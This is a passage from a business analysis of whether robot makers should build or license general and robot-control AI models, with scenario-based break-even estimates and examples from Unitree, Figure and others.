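If models became a commodity, a robot maker could buy one for almost nothing, but its competitors could too. Its profit would then depend on how hard its robot hardware and repair network were to copy. A company that sold only models could not recover its training costs from licences. It would have to charge for making robots work at customers' sites, or sell itself to a company that uses models to sell something else.

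### If only general models become cheap

Figure's founder was betting on this outcome when he ended the company's partnership with OpenAI in 2025. The general half costs little, so an integrated maker can concentrate its money on the control half and, if it succeeds, have a control model that its competitors can't download. By the table's illustrative figures, building the control half pays above about 101,000 robots.

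A robot maker that buys its models is in its weakest position here, because it depends on a few control specialists and can't easily replace them. It should pay more attention to the renewal terms than to the first year's price.

Firms that sell only control models, such as Physical Intelligence and Skild, would do well, though the rule limits what they can charge. A maker will pay at most F/N + c − h − q per robot, because above that price it would rather build its own model. With the same illustrative figures, the limit is about 2,000 yuan per robot for a maker with 500,000 robots and about 99,000 yuan for one with 20,000, although the smaller maker's customers might not pay that much. Specialists would have the most power over small makers and would tend to lose those customers as the customers grew. Language-model companies would earn little from robots.

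### If only control models become cheap

Nvidia's free GR00T models and the progress of general models at controlling robots directly both point towards models becoming a commodity. But the best general models are not yet interchangeable at this work. In a test reported by 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl with a real robot arm in 19 of 20 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in eight of 20.

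An integrated maker that had built only a control model would have wasted most of its money, and most makers could not afford to build the general model too. Du estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost the equivalent of about 2.3 billion yuan. That is more than Unitree's whole model budget, and GPT-4.5 is far behind today's best models.

A robotics company that buys instead of building would adapt a free control model and rent a general one. It could switch suppliers fairly easily if the two models communicated in plain sentences and at least two labs offered good enough general models. If one general model handled both planning and movement much better than any rival, the company would depend on the lab that made it for both.

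In this case, the leading language-model companies would earn most of the profit from models, and robotics companies would be one more group of customers. Control specialists would be worse off than in any other outcome except the one where everything becomes cheap.

### If neither becomes cheap

If a robot maker had to pay the illustrative 22,000 yuan for each of the two kinds of model, it would spend 44,000 yuan on every robot, about half the price of a basic G1. It would probably have thin margins, as Compaq did, while the suppliers of both models charged according to what the robot's work was worth.

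A successful integrated maker could gain the most. If it spent Unitree's budget on control and another 2.3 billion yuan on a general model, it would break even at about 108,000 robots, assuming each model costs 2,000 yuan to run.

That calculation assumes that both models work. If the maker has an even chance of failing and having to license both models anyway, it needs about 217,000 robots to break even on average. Volkswagen's experience with Cariad suggests that failure is a realistic possibility, even for a company with a lot of money.

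### Spending in stages

A maker doesn't have to commit the whole budget at the start. Unitree could spend about 674 million yuan in the first year and then apply the rule again, ignoring the money already spent. For the robots that will use the improved model, its advantage over the best open or licensed model available by then has to cover the second year's spending.

A company that stops building models and lets its researchers go can't quickly start again. A small team that adapts open models keeps some of the ability to build them, and it can judge whether a supplier's model is any good. The team could also expand if control models stay scarce.

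Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn't Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November that profitability was not the only way to measure a robotics company and that Unitree would do more in AI. After its share sale, Unitree, unlike most robot makers, can afford to spend several years on models that turn out not to be profitable.
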